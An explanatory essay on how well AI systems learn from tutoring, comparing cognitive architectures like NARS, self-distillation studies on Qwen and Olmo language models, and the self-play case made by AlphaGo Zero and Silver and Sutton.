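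The 2014 paper named three systems that might benefit from good early teaching. All three are cognitive architectures, designs for a general mind that starts with little knowledge and learns the rest from experience. Without knowledge, such a system can do little except explore, which takes far too long in a complex world. A tutor can direct the system to what matters or tell it what it needs to know.

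NARS, designed by Pei Wang, shows how well such a system can accept an explanation. A tutor can type a statement straight into its memory, and NARS attaches two numbers to it. If $w$ pieces of evidence bear on the statement and $w^+$ of them support it, then

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+1}$$

where $f$ is the share of favourable evidence and $c$ is the confidence. By default, a typed statement gets $f = 1$ and $c = 0.9$, so it counts as much as nine favourable observations. After nine bad experiences, $f$ falls to 0.5 and $c$ rises to about 0.95. The tutor can therefore see how much weight an explanation carries, and experience can gradually overrule a wrong one. Nobody can look up the equivalent numbers in a language model.

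These systems have achieved more modest results. AERA learned to take part in a simple television-style interview after observing people for about 20 hours, but this was learning from demonstration. Researchers have run a practical version of NARS on robots, and it has performed about as well as Q-learning on small tasks. OpenCog's developers have redesigned it as a new system called Hyperon. None of this work compared a tutored copy with an untutored one on a complex task, so it provides little evidence for or against the 2014 claim. Although nobody designed language models to be raised like children, they now fit the list of requirements better.

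### Do more capable learners gain more?

In *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (2022), Lampinen and colleagues added explanations to the example answers in prompts for 40 difficult tasks, using models with up to 280 billion weights. The explanations helped the largest model more than comparable text that didn't explain the answers. The smaller models didn't benefit from the explanations.

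The size a model needs has fallen considerably since then. In the SDPO study, before any training, Qwen3-8B solved about 28% of programming problems without help and 32.5% with only its test results in the prompt. It has about a thirty-fifth as many weights as the largest model of 2022, so how a model was trained must matter as well as its size.

Three comparisons measured whether larger models also gain more when the help goes into their weights.

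| Help and task | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO with test results, Qwen3 on programming | Slightly ahead of GRPO (rewards only) | 7.6 points ahead at 8 billion weights |
| SDPO with test results, Qwen2.5 on programming | Behind GRPO at 1.5 billion | Ahead at 7 billion |
| Worked examples, Qwen2.5 on science questions | Behind ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion | 4 points ahead at 7 billion, 7 points at 14 billion |

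This is probably because the model is its own teacher in all three, so a weak model misreads the feedback and then trains on its misreading. Hübotter and colleagues tried to protect small models by mixing the two signals, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's advantage and 10% on SDPO's. The mixture did much better than SDPO alone on Qwen3-0.6B and slightly worse on Qwen3-8B. Someone who has to tutor a small model should probably keep the rewards and use comments as a supplement.

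The first two rows are weaker evidence than they seem, because the SDPO programming tests reused the models' practice problems. The science comparison used separate test questions.

A model's size isn't enough, either. *Rebellious Student* (2026) tested SDPO on maths with the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had been pre-trained but not yet trained to follow instructions. The model's score fell to zero within 20 training steps.

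Instead of guessing from a model's size, a tutor can measure how much the help improves its answers before training. He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, compared this initial gap with the improvement after training for six kinds of prompt, including general advice, test results and another attempt's solution. For Qwen3-8B, the points fell close to a line:

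$$\text{improvement} \approx 1.49 \times \text{gap} - 0.003$$

If a Qwen3 model scores 30% alone and 40% with the help in its prompt, the gap is 10 points and the expected improvement is about 15 points. The slope of the line relating improvement to this gap stayed at about 1.5 across four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, so larger models gained more because their gaps were larger. For Olmo-3-7B the slope was only 0.66, which gives an improvement of about 7 points for the same gap. The line for one family of models therefore can't be used for another, but within a family it can rank several kinds of help after a few test runs.

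A small gap doesn't prove that the learner can't improve, for two reasons. The study trained and tested on LiveCodeBench, as SDPO did, so its line may predict progress on practised problems better than progress on new ones. And in Hübotter and colleagues' runs on single, very hard problems, SDPO helped even though the initial gap was close to zero. A gap of zero is still a good reason to try another kind of help first.

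### Where the trend breaks

Thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning and check and revise their steps before answering, can get worse when they teach themselves, even though they should be ideally suited to it. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models on maths problems. Each model's teacher was a copy of itself that could see the full solution. All five models' average scores across three mathematics competitions fell.

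| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

A teacher model with access to the solution has little need to express doubt, so it gives words such as "wait" and "maybe" a low probability. The learner copies this confidence and stops checking its work, even though it won't have the solution to the next problem. The trained models did as well as before or better when limited to short answers, but worse when they could think for longer.

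The harm came from letting the teacher see the solutions. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's average rose to 39.2% when Qwen3-8B taught it without seeing them, and fell to 35.0% when the same teacher could see them. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution. The weakest of the five models lost the most, which one would not expect if strong learners simply outgrow their tutors.

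In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) partly fixed the problem by adjusting the teacher's internal activity so that the teacher referred to the solution less and encouraged reconsideration more. The learner scored higher than with the unadjusted teacher and again checked its work as often as it had before training.

A more basic doubt is whether the solution teaches these models anything. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, gave the teacher six versions of the help for each maths problem, from the bare answer to a complete chain of reasoning, and compared them with a teacher that saw no help at all. The teacher used its thinking mode, while the learner practised on short, direct answers. The results for Qwen3-1.7B show how little the content mattered:

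| What the teacher saw | Learner's gain on new problems of the same kind |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 1.8 points |
| The answer to another problem | 1.7 points |
| The correct answer | 2.4 points |
| A polished solution | 3.1 points |
| The complete chain of reasoning | 2.4 points |

The polished solution added 1.3 points to what the learner gained without help, and even that difference was not statistically significant after correction for testing six versions. The learner improved most on problems that it had failed to answer directly but could already solve 62% of the time in thinking mode, so it seems to have become better at using an existing ability. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, also found no consistent benefit from the correct solution in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights.

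He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, trained models to move away from the teacher. If $p$ is the learner's probability for a word and $q$ is the teacher's, their target is proportional to $p^2/q$. Suppose the next word is either "wait" or "so", and the learner gives "wait" a probability of 10% while the teacher, which has the solution, gives it 2%. The target for "wait" is then about 38%. The learner comes to use words like "wait" more often, produces longer reasoning and gets more answers right. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B rose from 26.5% to 73.8% on the 2024 AIME. When the teacher was given solutions to unrelated problems instead, the score still reached 71.5%.

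That is a very large gain, but Kaur and colleagues found that the same model scored 75.8% on the same test with its thinking mode on. The training mostly recovered performance that a user could have had by turning that mode on.

All of these results come from maths, where the models already knew most of what they needed. The natural disasters are different, because thinking longer could not have helped the model work out which regions an earthquake had hit. Olmo-3-7B-Think shows the same contrast. It scored slightly lower after Kaur and colleagues taught it maths with solutions, but in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* its score on medical questions rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 23.5%. The two studies differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that the subject may matter more than whether the learner is a thinking model.

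A simple calculation shows how the gain could first rise and then fall with ability. Suppose a learner already has a share $k$ of the knowledge a task needs, and its chance of making use of an explanation of the rest is also $k$. Its expected gain is then

$$k(1-k)$$

which is 0.09 for a learner that has 10% of the knowledge, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.09 again at 90%. Real learners won't follow this curve exactly. But it explains why larger models could gain more from comments on programming while strong models gain almost nothing from solutions to maths problems. It also means that "strong" is relative to the task. A leading model has a high $k$ in competition maths and a low one in the unwritten habits of a particular hospital.

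Developers still use written help on strong models. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes how the company trained a coding model with ordinary rewards and with short hints placed at the exact point where the model could have done better. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the hints dealt with errors such as an incorrect tool call, and the finished model rivalled GPT-5.5 at coding for a lower price. Neither account separates the effect of the hints from that of the other training, so we know the company found them worth using but can't tell how much they helped.

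### The case for letting the learner work alone

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, is the best-known argument against tutoring. The original AlphaGo began by imitating strong human Go players. AlphaGo Zero received only the rules and played against itself, starting with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A similar network that DeepMind trained on human games predicted expert moves more accurately but played worse.

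Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew on the field's history in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises his conclusion that people keep trying to build their intuitions into algorithms, but methods with little built-in knowledge and a lot of computing power keep overtaking those algorithms. The mistake is tempting because human knowledge often helps at first. A tutor's hints could likewise improve a system's performance early in training but limit how good it eventually becomes.

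Reasoning models are a more recent example. In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason from automatic checks of its answers and their format, without any examples of good reasoning. Its score on the 2024 AIME math exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek started training its main model, R1, on thousands of readable examples, so people still had to help with readability, which the checks didn't measure.

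David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton make the full case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* describes their three periods: an era of simulation, which includes AlphaGo, an era of human data, which began with GPT-3, and an era of experience, which began with AlphaProof in 2024. AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand proofs by people, generated a hundred million more, and learned from a formal proof checker. It went on to earn a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton expect future systems to also go beyond human knowledge, by acting in the world and learning from the results.

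Silver and Sutton argue against some kinds of human help but not others, and a system that learns to bake illustrates the difference.

| What the person provides | Example | Silver and Sutton's view |
|---|---|---|
| Data to imitate | A collection of cake recipes | A useful start, but not enough to go beyond what people know |
| A judgement made in advance | A rater reads two recipes and picks the better one | Limits the learner to ideas the rater can appreciate |
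| A report of the result | Someone eats the cake and says it was dry | Real experience, and a good basis for reward |

The usual comparisons between a language model's answers mostly fall in the second row, because raters seldom try the advice they are judging. Coaching can fall in the third row. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a related system that turns users' interactions with a coding model into rewards and can produce an updated model every five hours.

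Explanations are harder to classify. "The cake was dry because the oven was too hot" combines a report of the result with a human theory about its cause. A learner that can bake another cake at a lower temperature can test the theory, and if the theory is right, the learner needs many fewer trial cakes. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* makes a related objection that Silver and Sutton's account leaves out one of the main ways people learn, which is from others through language. This seems right, though it supports letting the learner test what it hears rather than having it imitate more.

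### What decides the matter

Unlike most tasks, Go has rules that settle who has won and an opponent that can improve at the same rate as the learner. With such an opponent, the learner wins about half its games even when both players are terrible, so rewards don't become sparse. A learner that must get ten choices all right has no such opponent and starts with a success rate of about one in a thousand. In the science tests in *I-SDPO*, methods that used extra help improved quickly early in training, while successful attempts were still rare. This supports giving help mainly until the learner can sometimes succeed without it.

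Each practice game of Go also takes a program little time and costs almost nothing. A robot that needed 4.9 million attempts at a task, at three minutes each, would take about 28 years. A system that assists a surgeon or advises on lawsuits can't make millions of mistakes, however quickly it works. A tutor's time can cost more than running a simulator but less than a damaged machine.

Automatic checking may be the most important of these conditions, because models have improved so quickly where it is available. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether leading AI agents can do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If learning alone works best where a program can check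 the result, human comments should help most with open-ended work.

That inference is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly. The reviewers judged finished papers and did not coach the agents, so the result doesn't show that coaching would have helped. The gap could also be closing without tutors. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports on 12 models from a three-year period that tried to reproduce the same piece of research. Finer measurements showed steady progress that a simple verdict of useful or useless would have hidden. Most studies of tutoring used maths, programming or games because their results are easy to score, so researchers have mostly tested tutors where learners need them least. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that benchmarks in general favour tasks that people can specify precisely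 and grade automatically.

The tutor also has to know something the learner doesn't. By 2017, human Go players no longer had this advantage over the strongest Go programs. But a tutor doesn't have to be better at the whole task. People have trained a program to beat them at the Atari game Bowling, and a user who wants a yes-or-no answer knows that better than any model. However capable the learner becomes, the tutor still knows things it doesn't, such as the tutor's preferences, private facts and the purpose of a rule.

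The tutor's answer may not even have to be right. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, put a larger model's reasoning in the teacher's prompt and found that whether it ended in the correct answer made little difference. With ordinary fine-tuning, which imitates the reasoning directly, wrong answers produced much weaker learners. A tutor who isn't sure of the solutions should therefore avoid having the learner copy them. In other maths studies, though, the content of a solution added little, so wrong answers may have done little harm in self-distillation because the learner wasn't using the answers, not because it could cope with bad ones.

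Someone choosing a system to tutor can start with the type of learner. In the table, "strong" means the effect is large and has held up in more than one setting, "moderate" means fair comparisons exist but are few or small, and "weak" means the support is mainly argument or isolated demonstrations.

| Learner | Help that suits it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Game player in a fast simulator with frequent rewards | None beyond the rules and an opponent of its own level | Strong |
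| Simulated learner with sparse rewards | Instructions until it can succeed sometimes, then practice alone | Moderate, mostly with programs as tutors |
| Physical robot | Short corrections of its own mistakes, and spoken steps for movements it already knows | Moderate for corrections, weak for speech |
| System with explicit rules | Reasons and exceptions, added as new rules | Moderate with programs as coaches, weak with ordinary users |
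| Cognitive architecture such as NARS | Direct statements and demonstrations | Weak |
| Neural network that may rely on an accidental cue | Marks on what doesn't matter, or explanations it has to predict | Moderate |
| Language model with up to about 3 billion weights | Good answers to imitate, and rewards | Moderate |
| Instruction-trained model with about 7 to 14 billion weights | Worked examples for new facts and skills, and comments alongside rewards | Moderate for new facts, weak for solving new kinds of problem |
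| Thinking model on tasks a program can check | Rewards, or a stronger teacher that doesn't see the solution | Strong for rewards, moderate for the teacher |
| Leading language model on open-ended work | Reasons for its rules, users' preferences and expert comments | Moderate for reasons, weak for the rest |
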